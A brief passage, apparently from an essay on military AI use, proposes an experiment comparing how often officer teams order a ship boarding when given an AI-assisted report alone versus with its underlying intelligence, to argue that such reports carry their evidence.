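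Researchers could learn more from the ship case by running it as an experiment. They could give half of the officer teams the finished report and the other half the same claim with the original intelligence attached, then count how many teams in each group ordered a boarding. If the second group ordered far fewer boardings, the Pentagon could require every AI-assisted report to include its evidence, whether or not AGI is close.
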